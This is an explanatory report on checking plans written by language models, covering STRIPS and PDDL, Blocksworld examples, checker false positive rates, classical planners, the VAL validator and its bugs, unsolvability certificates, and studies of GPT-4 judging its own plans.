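# Checking multi-step plans made by language models: self-verification and generate-then-verify audits

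## What a plan is and what it means to check one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Textbook examples are simple, such as moving a package by truck from one city to another or rearranging a few blocks on a table with a robot hand. For decades, specialised programs called planners found such sequences by search. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write plans too, and users can also ask them whether a finished plan is correct. A model can be good at writing plans but poor at judging them, or the reverse.

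Engineers often combine generation and checking in a generate-then-verify system. A generator proposes plans, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and only the accepted plans are used. The generator and checker may be the same model, two different models, or a model and a conventional program. How far we can rely on the accepted plans depends first on having an exact definition of "correct", and planning is one of the few fields that has one.

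### Three blocks and a robot hand

STRIPS, a formalism from 1971 that still underlies most work in the field, represents the state of the world at any moment as a list of facts. Any fact not on the list is false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as a pair of files. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes them as a domain file, which sets out the possible relationships and actions, and a task file, which names the objects, the initial state and the goal. Together they form the specification, the written rules and goal against which a checker judges a plan.

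An example planning problem has three blocks, A, B and C, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. This domain is usually called Blocksworld, and the PDDL file *4 Op-blocks world* defines four actions for it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same four in its prompts for language models.

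| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

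Six actions are enough to build the tower. To check them, one starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions are on the list, adds and deletes the facts in its effects, and then does the same for the next action.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B on table; A, B clear; holding C |
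| 2 | put-down C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up B | A, C on table; A, C clear; holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A, C on table; A, B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick-up A | B on C; C on table; B clear; holding A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

The last state contains both goal facts. Another plan begins the same way but works on the goal facts in the order the task lists them, first A on B, then B on C.

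| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (after the same two actions) | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up A | B, C on table; B, C clear; holding A |
| 4 | stack A on B | A on B; B, C on table; A, C clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick-up B | not allowed: B is not clear |
| 6 | stack B on C | never reached |

The second plan fails at step 5 because A is on top of B. The step's other two preconditions hold, since B is on the table and the hand is empty. Otherwise, the plan looks about as good as the first. It is the same length and uses the same kinds of action, and each line serves some part of the goal. Planners of the early 1970s that pursued one subgoal at a time had trouble with this same task, which became known as the Sussman anomaly.

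A checker that applied effects without checking preconditions would still pass the bad plan. Picking up B does not delete the fact "A on B", and stacking B on C adds "B on C". Both goal facts then hold, in a final state where B is both clear and underneath A. Checking only the final state is therefore not enough, and the standard definition covers every step. In the notation of *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026), a plan a₁, …, aₙ produces states s₁, …, sₙ₊₁. The first is the initial state, and each later one comes from its predecessor by removing the facts the action makes false and adding those it makes true. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state where it is taken and sₙ₊₁ satisfies the goal.

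This definition depends on how failed preconditions are treated. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) lets an action whose preconditions fail do nothing. If we add a second "stack A on B" to the end of the good plan, it remains a solution under his rule but becomes invalid under the stricter one. The bad plan fails under both, because if step 5 does nothing, the hand has nothing to stack at step 6. Whether a plan is valid, and whether a checker has made a mistake, therefore depends on the specification.

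### What acceptance is worth

A checker can accept an invalid plan, which is a false positive, or reject a valid one, which is a false negative. A sound checker never produces a false positive under its specification. Programs that replay PDDL plans aim for this guarantee, and VAL is the standard one. A sound checker can still produce false negatives, and even a useless checker that rejects every plan is sound.

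"Sound" has other meanings in related work. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp call a planner sound if it produces only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) defines soundness as the probability that a checker rejects a wrong solution, so a checker can be 80% sound. In this report, a sound checker is guaranteed to reject every wrong plan, and rates are written with their own letters.

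Let p be the share of proposed plans that are valid, t the share of valid plans that the checker accepts, and f the share of invalid plans that it accepts. Out of N proposals, p·N are valid, and p·t·N of these pass. The other (1 − p)·N are invalid, and (1 − p)·f·N of these pass too. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 plans, of which 200 are valid, and the checker accepts 90% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. It accepts 180 valid plans and 80 invalid ones, so 69% of the accepted plans are valid. That is a large improvement on 20%, but probably less than most people would expect from a checker that is right 90% of the time. The result depends heavily on p, the share of generated plans that are valid. If only 10 of the 1,000 plans are valid, the same checker accepts 9 valid plans and 99 invalid ones, so just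 8% of the accepted plans are valid. If 950 are valid, the figure is above 99%.

A check helps only if it raises the share of valid plans among those it accepts, which means p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f) > p. Dividing by p and rearranging gives (1 − p)·t > (1 − p)·f. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this reduces to t > f, so the checker must accept valid plans at a higher rate than invalid ones. Given 200 valid plans and 800 invalid ones, a checker that accepts 90% of each passes 180 valid and 720 invalid, and the valid share stays at 20%. A checker that accepts half the valid plans and 90% of the invalid ones lowers that share to about 12%.

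More attempts do not remove this limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls the formula's value the "precision ceiling" and works out how fast repeated sampling approaches it. If a system draws N independent proposals for one task and picks at random among those accepted, its chance of choosing a valid one is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the share of all proposals that the checker accepts. In the first example, s is 0.26, so the chance is 18% with one attempt and 66% with ten, and it never exceeds 69%. Extra sampling can make up for a low t, because a valid plan will eventually be accepted, but it cannot make up for f.

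All three letters also vary from task to task. Asking again helps little when errors repeat. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. The value of f depends on the wrong answers as well as the checker. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model asked about France's capital can dismiss "Banana" far more easily than "London". In the blocks example, a plan that opens by picking up A while C is still on top of it is wrong at the first line, whereas the bad plan above doesn't fail until the fifth. A false positive rate measured on obvious errors may therefore tell us little about the rate for subtle ones.

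### Is checking easier than producing?

Many designers of these systems assume that checking a plan is easier than making one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, trace this assumption to computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory problems require. The argument is a good one for planning, but it has limits.

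Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A divide-and-conquer method shows that the problem is in PSPACE. To determine whether one state can lead to another within N steps, the method tries every possible midpoint and checks each half in the same way. It stores only about log N states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of midpoints. The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE because STRIPS actions can simulate, step by step, any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) whose memory is polynomially bounded. A fast method for all planning tasks would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and complexity theorists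 generally assume that no such method exists.

Replay takes little computation by comparison. For each action, the checker looks up a few preconditions and updates a few facts, so the running time is polynomial in the length of the plan and the size of its actions.

Checking a plan by replay can take a long time because the plan itself can be long. With n possible facts there are 2ⁿ conceivable states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, a bound due to Bylander. The three-block task has 16 possible facts, so the bound is 65,535 actions, though six suffice. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, however, needs 2ᵏ − 1 moves for k discs, so even reading the plan takes exponential time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, study how long shortest plans can get when every action has just one precondition and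 one effect. With five variables, shortest plans reach at most 29 actions, against a bound of 31. With six, they reach at most 39, against a bound of 63. The researchers conjecture that this growth is slower than exponential but have no proof. If plan length in this fragment is polynomial, replay can check the plans in polynomial time, which would place the fragment in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

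The second catch, which matters more for tests of language models, is that PSPACE-completeness describes the hardest tasks that can be written in STRIPS, and Blocksworld is not among them. Bylander observes that one can always unstack all the blocks onto the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This method gives the valid six-action plan above for the three blocks. Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, but finding some plan is easy, so a conventional program has little trouble finding or checking a plan in one of the favourite domains for testing language models.

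A language model may not use the efficient method. Complexity classes describe what the best algorithm needs as tasks grow, but a model asked whether a plan is valid may either write out every state or judge the plan by its general appearance. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity should be largely irrelevant to a model's performance to the extent that the model works by approximate retrieval, that is, by recalling text similar to what it has seen. Their argument depends heavily on that condition. A model that writes out every state is in a real sense replaying the plan, and its accuracy then depends on how reliably it tracks the facts over many steps.

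Evidence from outside planning suggests that a task's formal difficulty can differ from how hard a model finds it. Sudoku in its general form is hard to solve and easy to check. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models solve four-by-four Sudokus, judge their own solutions, and keep those they rated best. Among four sizes of the Qwen-2 model, the largest improved by 17 percentage points from 9% accuracy, and the other three gained practically nothing. Yet most of the models in the study did gain on school arithmetic, where checking has a much smaller formal advantage. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic in training and very little checked Sudoku. Models can also find checking easier when complexity theory gives it no advantage. When Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, the models learned to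 recognise the facts before they could produce them. What a model finds easy seems to depend a good deal on its training, so one has to measure it.

### Two different gaps

The self-verification gap, which is easily confused with similarly named measures, is the difference between a model's verdicts on its own plans and the plans' actual validity. To measure it, researchers have the model judge its plans, replay the same plans with a sound checker, and count both the invalid plans the model accepted and the valid plans it rejected. Tests of GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 used this method.

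The generation-verification gap is a measure used in research on self-improvement, where a model filters its own outputs and then trains on the ones it keeps. Song and colleagues define it as the average score of a generator's outputs after weighting or filtering by a checker's verdicts, minus the average score before. For a single task and a yes-or-no checker, the gap is the share of accepted plans that are valid, minus p. In the first worked example, it is 69 − 20 = 49 percentage points. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) calculate the same difference over a whole dataset and call it "verifier gain".

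These quantities can rank two models in opposite orders. If a model writes 950 valid plans out of 1,000 and declares all 1,000 correct, only 5% of its verdicts are wrong. Yet filtering by those verdicts gains nothing, and its false positive rate is 100% because it accepts every invalid plan. A weaker model might write 200 valid plans out of 1,000 and accept only 40 of them. It misjudges 160 plans, or 16%, more than three times as many as the first model. But every plan it accepts is valid, so filtering raises the share of valid plans by 80 points, from 20% to 100%. A researcher building a training loop would much prefer the second model as a checker, as would anyone who has to act on an accepted plan and has time to wait for one.

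Some results appear to conflict because the studies measured different things. Song and colleagues measured how much models gained by filtering their own answers, and found gains of less than one point on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues, who report an early lead for recognition, mainly measured how well models judged candidate answers that someone else supplied.

### When a check counts as an audit

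A company that lets a model plan its warehouse moves may be content with a check that works most of the time, but an insurer or a regulator has to rely on the result without having built the system. The idea of an audit is useful for such outsiders. The *Audit* entry in the glossary of the European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces the ISO 9000:2015 definition: a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far an object meets set criteria, carried out by people who are not responsible for that object. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to companies that develop advanced AI. They want auditors to be free to set their own criteria rather than validate whatever approach the company has picked, and they want procedures to be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible.

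Both texts apply fairly directly to plans, though neither is about them. An audit of a plan is a check whose result an outsider can rely on without trusting whoever or whatever made the plan. This definition is narrower than ISO's, which also includes internal audits. Such an audit requires four things.

1. **A specification that the generator did not control.** Delete the word "clear" from the preconditions of pick-up, and the bad plan for the three blocks becomes valid. A sound checker would then accept it, and would be right to do so under the rules it was given.

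2. **A checker with known error rates.** Either someone has shown the checker to be sound, so that f is zero, or someone has measured t and f on plans like those the generator actually writes. Without an estimate of p as well, an outsider still cannot work out what an acceptance is worth.

3. **Independence from the generator.** A model that lost track of the block on top of B while writing the plan may well lose track of it again while checking. Using a second model only helps to the extent that its mistakes are different ones, and the mathematics judges that Iyengar analysed show how much they can overlap.

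4. **A record that others can recheck.** The tables of states above are such a record. A reader who doubts the verdict on the bad plan can go to step 5, look for "B clear" in the state left by step 4, and see that it is missing. The bare answer "invalid" would have been just as correct, but an outsider could only have taken it on trust.

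## How classical planners and the validator VAL keep steps consistent

A classical planner would not produce the bad plan for the three blocks, because once A is on B, picking up B is no longer a possible action. Most modern planners avoid such errors through forward search, which starts in the initial state and tries actions until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a forward-search planner that won the classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a descendant of it that won in 2008 and is still used as a baseline in tests of language models.

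### Searching forward from the initial state

Fast Downward begins by translating the PDDL files into a more compact form. In one of Helmert's delivery tasks, PDDL needs eleven yes-or-no facts to record where a parcel is: seven places, three cars and a truck. Only one of them can be true at a time, so the planner replaces them with a single variable that has eleven values. It then repeats these steps:

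1. Take the most promising state from the frontier, the collection of states that the search has reached but not yet explored.
2. If this state satisfies the goal, trace the recorded actions back to the initial state and return them as the plan.
3. Otherwise, find every action whose preconditions hold in the state.
4. For each of these actions, compute the exact state that results.
5. Put the new states on the frontier, and record which state and action led to each.

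The planner judges how promising a state is with a heuristic, an estimate of how far the state is from the goal. The other steps are exact. The three-block task has 18 actions once the block names are filled in, and only two of them, picking up B and unstacking C from A, are applicable at the start. Some of the competition's satellite tasks have almost a million actions, too many to test one by one, so Fast Downward sorts them in advance into a decision tree. It then follows the branches that match the current state to find only the applicable actions.

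A poor heuristic slows the search but cannot make it return an invalid plan. Suppose the heuristic counts the goal facts that are still missing, and the search breaks ties by taking the oldest state first. On the three blocks, the search soon tries stacking B on C, which achieves one goal fact. But C is still on A, and the only possible move is to take B off again. Later the search reaches the state where the bad plan goes wrong, with A on B and B still on the table. The only applicable actions there are picking up C and lifting A off B, so the search never generates the bad plan's fifth step. It tries stacking C on A before abandoning that branch. It returns the valid six-action plan after exploring 13 of the 22 reachable states, while a perfect heuristic would have needed six.

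The search reaches each recorded state from its predecessor by an action whose preconditions hold, and it stops only at a state that satisfies the goal. The actions it traces back therefore form a valid plan. Replacing the heuristic's values with random numbers would slow the search but would not make the plan invalid, because validity doesn't depend on the heuristic.

Planners often compute their estimates from an inaccurate version of the task. The FF heuristic, which LAMA uses in a modified form, ignores everything that actions make false. In this simplified task the bad plan works, since B stays clear even after A is placed on it. This does no harm because the planner uses the simplified solution only to estimate distance and to suggest which actions to try first. Helmert contrasts this with ABSTRIPS, a planner from 1974 that solved a simplified task and then tried to fill in the missing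 steps. If the simplification was poor, ABSTRIPS could spend a long time trying to complete a plan that could not be made to work.

LAMA's results show how poor guidance can hurt a planner's search. Its heuristics took action costs into account because the 2008 competition rewarded low-cost plans. Richter and Westphal found that the cost-aware version of the FF heuristic did significantly worse than the ordinary one, and that in some domains a search that ignored cost solved far more tasks. LAMA's second heuristic made up for much of this loss. It counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan, such as "A clear" in the blocks task.

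Besides ordering the search, heuristics can rule states out. Fast Downward treats a state as a dead end if its main heuristic returns an infinite estimate. Sometimes the goal is still reachable from such a state, though Helmert found these cases rare. If every state on the frontier looks like a dead end, the planner runs a more reliable test before reporting that the task is unsolvable, and restarts with the FF heuristic if the test contradicts the main one. A heuristic error could therefore make the planner miss a valid plan, but could not make it produce an invalid one.

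### Causal links

Partial-order planners keep steps consistent without tracking states. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblitt, 1991) describes an influential version of the method. The planner starts with the goal and adds steps that achieve parts of it, leaving their order open for as long as possible. When it uses one step to satisfy a precondition of another, it records a causal link, which consists of the condition, the step that supplies it and the step that needs it. A threat is any other step that makes the condition false and could fall between those two. The planner removes a threat by ordering that step before the one that supplies the condition or after the one that needs it. If neither is possible, it backtracks and looks for a different step to supply the condition.

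For the three blocks, the most important links are these:

| Condition | Supplied by | Needed by | Threat | Where the threatening step must go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C clear | initial state | unstack C from A | stack B on C | after unstack C from A |
| A clear | unstack C from A | pick-up A | none | |
| hand empty | put-down C | pick-up B | pick-up A | after pick-up B |
| B clear | initial state | pick-up B | stack A on B | after pick-up B |
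| B clear | stack B on C | stack A on B | pick-up B | before stack B on C |

The two links for "B clear" rule out the bad plan. Picking up B requires B to be clear, and stacking A on B would undo that. The planner can't put the stacking step before the initial state, so it must put it after picking up B. Stacking A on B also requires B to be clear, but it can't rely on the initial state because B has been picked up since then. Only the step that puts B down on C can make B clear again. B must therefore be on C before A goes on B, and since the hand holds one block at a time, the only possible order is that of the valid plan.

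In a finished plan of this kind, a reader can look up the step that supplies each precondition and check that no step in between undoes it. The links also show which later steps would be affected if someone removed an earlier one. With a plain list of actions, the reader has to work this out.

### Replaying a plan with VAL

Soundness proofs apply to a planner's algorithm, but the program can still have bugs, and two teams can interpret the same PDDL file differently. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, point out that even a planner with a soundness proof is sound only relative to its developers' interpretation of the language. An independent validator checks every planner's plans against the same interpretation. The organisers of the 2002 planning competition used VAL to check several thousand plans.

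For an ordinary sequence of actions, VAL replays the plan state by state, as in the tables for the three blocks, and tracks any numbers that the actions change. PDDL also allows actions that take time, such as driving for an hour. VAL treats the start and end of such an action as two instantaneous actions. Some conditions, called invariants, must hold throughout the action, for example that the battery never drops below a certain level. VAL checks these just before every other event during the action, and again at its end.

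In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed mode names the failed action, and a further option produces advice on what would have to change. If a precondition has several parts, the advice lists only those that are unmet. For the bad blocks plan, the advice would be to make "B clear" true before step 5. VAL does not generally work out which actions would achieve this, because in the worst case that is as hard as planning itself. But if only one action could supply the missing condition, VAL proposes it.

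*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) gives an example in which the Mars lander Beagle 2 must photograph a rock called "peanuts" through a microscope. VAL rejected the plan because no action had focused the microscope and the arm was not in position. Only one action in the domain could focus the microscope, so VAL inserted it, along with an extra arm movement. The new focusing action then had an unmet precondition of its own. The designers left such flaws for the next round so that a human planner could accept, reject or change each repair.

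Replaying a plan is fast as long as changes happen in discrete steps. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) ran VAL on Fast Downward's plans for 27 competition domains, and it never took longer than about 0.63 seconds.

Continuous change is much harder to check. Howey and colleagues give the example of an invariant that requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above zero between t = 0 and t = 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end but −1 at t = 1, so a checker that looked only at the endpoints would wrongly accept the plan. VAL has to find out whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in the interval, and it may first have to solve differential equations to obtain the curve. According to Howey and Long's *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, in 2003 VAL could guarantee a verdict only if all continuous effects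 were linear, or if they were polynomial and no invariant was above degree two. Later versions accepted more kinds of change, and VAL approximates the solution numerically for some of them.

### Checking the checker

Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL, which researchers routinely describe as sound, sometimes accepted invalid plans. Their example uses four objects named O, OA, OB and AOB. An action requires a relation P to hold between OA and OB, but in the current state P holds only between O and AOB. VAL accepts the action anyway, presumably because the names in both pairs spell OAOB when joined. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition instances.

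The false positives never appeared on the competition tasks, so they went unnoticed through years of use. They are unlikely to affect a benchmark that uses ordinary names. An auditor has more reason to worry, because whoever writes the task file chooses the names and could in principle choose ones that trigger the error. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the maintainers.

Their solution was a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They first defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical proofs in which a small core checks every inference. This definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote a faster program for checking plans and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. The theorem therefore rules out both false positives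 and false negatives.

The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the interface that displays the result, and it relies on Isabelle being correct. A proof also cannot establish that the definition captures what people mean by a valid plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich tested their definition by proving that it agrees with an older account of STRIPS, but someone still has to read it, which is far easier than reading all of VAL's optimised C++ code.

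The proof comes with little loss of speed. In one domain, all three validators in the study accepted the same 70 plans. On the slowest plan, VAL took 0.5 seconds and the verified validator took 1.3 seconds. INVAL, an unverified program written to follow the PDDL definitions closely, took 51 seconds.

### Checking that no plan exists

A planner may also report that a task has no solution, which leaves no plan to replay. The organisers of the first competition for detecting unsolvable tasks had no way to verify such claims, so they discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from any domain in which it wrongly called a task unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that systems built on language models recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes.

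Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced a form of evidence that a separate program can check. The planner hands over a description of a set of states with three properties:

- The set contains the initial state.
- It contains no goal state.
- No action leads out of it.

If all three hold, then every sequence of actions from the start stays inside the set and never reaches the goal.

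The three-block problem becomes unsolvable if we remove the unstack action, because C then stays on A and A can never move. A certificate of this is the set of all states in which A is not clear, the hand is not holding A, and A is not on B. The initial state is in the set, and no goal state is, because the goal requires A to be on B. To leave the set, an action would have to make A clear, put A in the hand, or put A on B. Picking up A requires A to be clear already. Stacking A on B requires the hand to be holding A, and so does every remaining action that could make A clear. No action therefore leads out of the set, so the certificate is correct. The set contains 8,192 of the 65,536 conceivable states, but a reader can check the certificate in a minute without listing any of them.

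Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all states reachable from the start always qualifies, but describing that set compactly can be difficult. Eriksson and colleagues identify several kinds of logical formula for which checking takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. They also show that planners based on quite different methods can produce these certificates with tolerable extra computation. However, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that in most planning formalisms certificates are exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal.

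Wang and Abdulaziz extend the idea to actions that take time. A verified program translates the task into a network of timed automata, a standard model of systems with clocks. A complicated, unverified tool then searches this network and outputs a certificate, which a second verified program checks. Errors in the search tool cannot lead to a false claim that no plan exists, because the second program would reject the faulty certificate. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) presents certificates that a plan is optimal, which replaying the plan also cannot establish.

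### Where the guarantees stop

These guarantees all depend on the specification, so even a verified validator cannot detect that a precondition is missing from the PDDL file. A complete file can still be ambiguous. Abdulaziz and Lammich left out a PDDL feature that lets a type have several alternative parent types, because existing validators seemed to handle it differently.

Forward search can also run out of time or memory before it finds a plan. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task and left 156 of the 360 tasks unsolved. When the search runs out of time, the user still doesn't know whether a plan exists and has no certificate for either answer.

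Finally, in some formalisms checking a plan is hard even when every change is discrete. The best-known case is hierarchical planning, where the specification gives a broad task, such as delivering a parcel, and methods for breaking it down into smaller tasks and eventually into actions. A plan is valid only if its actions can be carried out and result from breaking down the original task in a permitted way. Given only the list of actions, a checker has to find methods that could have produced it, and there may be a great many combinations to try. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in 2015 that this problem is NP-complete, even for very simple hierarchical tasks and even when the actions are already known to be executable in the given order. The difficulty disappears if the planner also outputs the breakdown it used, because the checker can then confirm each method in turn.

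## GPT-4 checking its own plans, 2023–2024

VAL requires a PDDL file, and most planning tasks people give a language model do not come with one. In early 2023 many researchers hoped that models could criticise and then improve their own answers without an outside checker.

### The early hope

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where answers can't be proved right or wrong. For example, the preference score for GPT-4's conversational replies rose from 25% to 75%. GPT-4's score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the models rarely detected their mistakes. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's comment was that everything looked good.

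In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, finds out whether it failed, writes itself a note about why and tries again. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, and Shinn and colleagues called self-reflection an "emergent property" of language models. But the signal that something had gone wrong often came from outside the model. In the household tasks, a hand-written rule triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In a test on trivia questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one and reported to the agent whether they matched.

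Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own reasoning without outside help. When they used the correct answers to decide when GPT-4 should stop revising, its score on school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, the score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They also found that some of the gains earlier studies had reported from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one *Self-Refine* task, a model must write text that uses a long list of given words. With clearer initial instructions, a single answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

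### Fifteen rounds of plan and critique

A group at Arizona State University ran the same kind of test on planning, where a program can check both the plan and the criticism. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used Blocksworld. A companion workshop paper, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), used graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Stechly and colleagues then combined these with two more domains, including the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24.

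The other was Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so a classical planner can solve both versions equally easily.

The self-critique loop worked as follows:

1. A program translated the task into English, and GPT-4 wrote a plan.
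2. A separate prompt gave GPT-4 the rules, the task and the plan, and asked whether the plan was valid and, if not, why it failed.
3. If GPT-4 called the plan valid, the loop stopped and returned it.
4. Otherwise, GPT-4 received all the earlier plans and criticisms and wrote a new plan.

If the loop reached 15 rounds, it stopped and the latest plan counted as the answer. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 in step 2 with a sound checker that reported the first error it found. The checker was VAL for the planning domains and a short program for each of the others. Each domain had 100 tasks.

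| Domain | Single answer | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |

Self-critique lowered scores in three domains in these experiments, which people often cite as proof that it makes plans worse. The drops in Mystery Blocksworld and the Game of 24 were only a few tasks each. In Blocksworld, self-critique solved 15 more tasks than a single answer did, but 32 fewer than checking with VAL.

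One of the transcripts that Stechly and colleagues published contains several kinds of error. The orange block starts on yellow, yellow is on red, and blue is on the table. The goal is a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red and red on orange. GPT-4's first plan fails at the ninth action, which picks up red while blue is on top of it. GPT-4 rejected the plan, but it objected to the seventh action instead, falsely claiming that blue was on top of yellow. It then rejected a second plan for the right reason. Every action in the third plan is possible, but the plan builds a tower with yellow on orange, orange on blue and blue on red, which meets only one of the three goal conditions. GPT-4 declared this plan valid, and the loop stopped.

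### How often GPT-4 misjudged a plan

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fixed set of answers to judge so they could measure the checker separately. For each Blocksworld task, they used a correct plan, a plan with an impossible action, a plan that missed the goal, a random plan and a plan that GPT-4 had written. The sets for the other domains were similar.

| Domain | Invalid answers accepted (false positives) | Valid answers rejected (false negatives) |
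|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18.55% (64 of 345) | 15.48% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |

In Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost everything. Its overall accuracy hides this, because most of the answers in the test sets were wrong. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but a checker that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring GPT-4 scored 72.4%, which is worse than the 76.4% for rejecting everything. (For Blocksworld the paper prints an accuracy of 71.8%, but 88 errors in 500 plans would give 82.4%.)

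GPT-4's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. Forty of its own Blocksworld plans contained an impossible action. It called 25 of them invalid, but never correctly identified the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions. For 72 of the 100 correct colourings in the test set, its criticism cited a connection that did not exist. Anyone who used these criticisms as an audit record would have had to redo the check.

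### What the error rates predict

The formula for the share of accepted plans that are valid gives a rough idea of how well such a checker should do. Neither paper makes this calculation. For Blocksworld, take p as 0.40, the success rate of a single answer. GPT-4 accepted 84.5% of valid plans and 18.55% of invalid ones, so the valid share should be

0.40 × 0.845 / (0.40 × 0.845 + 0.60 × 0.1855) ≈ 75%.

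For graph colouring, the same calculation gives 11%, lower than the 16% for a single answer. GPT-4 accepted only 4.2% of correct colourings but 6.5% of incorrect ones, so its approval was evidence that a colouring was wrong. The prediction is 29% for the Game of 24 and 19% for Mystery Blocksworld, though the Mystery Blocksworld figure is based on only five accepted plans.

The loops did worse than predicted in every domain, partly because the fixed test sets were too easy. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random Blocksworld plans and 98 of the 100 plans built to miss the goal. Among its own plans, it accepted 17 of the 45 invalid ones (38%) and rejected only 2 of the 55 valid ones. With these rates, the prediction for Blocksworld falls from 75% to 63%. In the run that Valmeekam and colleagues describe, 54 of the 92 final plans GPT-4 approved were valid (59%). For the Game of 24, the published counts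 imply that GPT-4 also accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions, which lowers the prediction from 29% to 11%.

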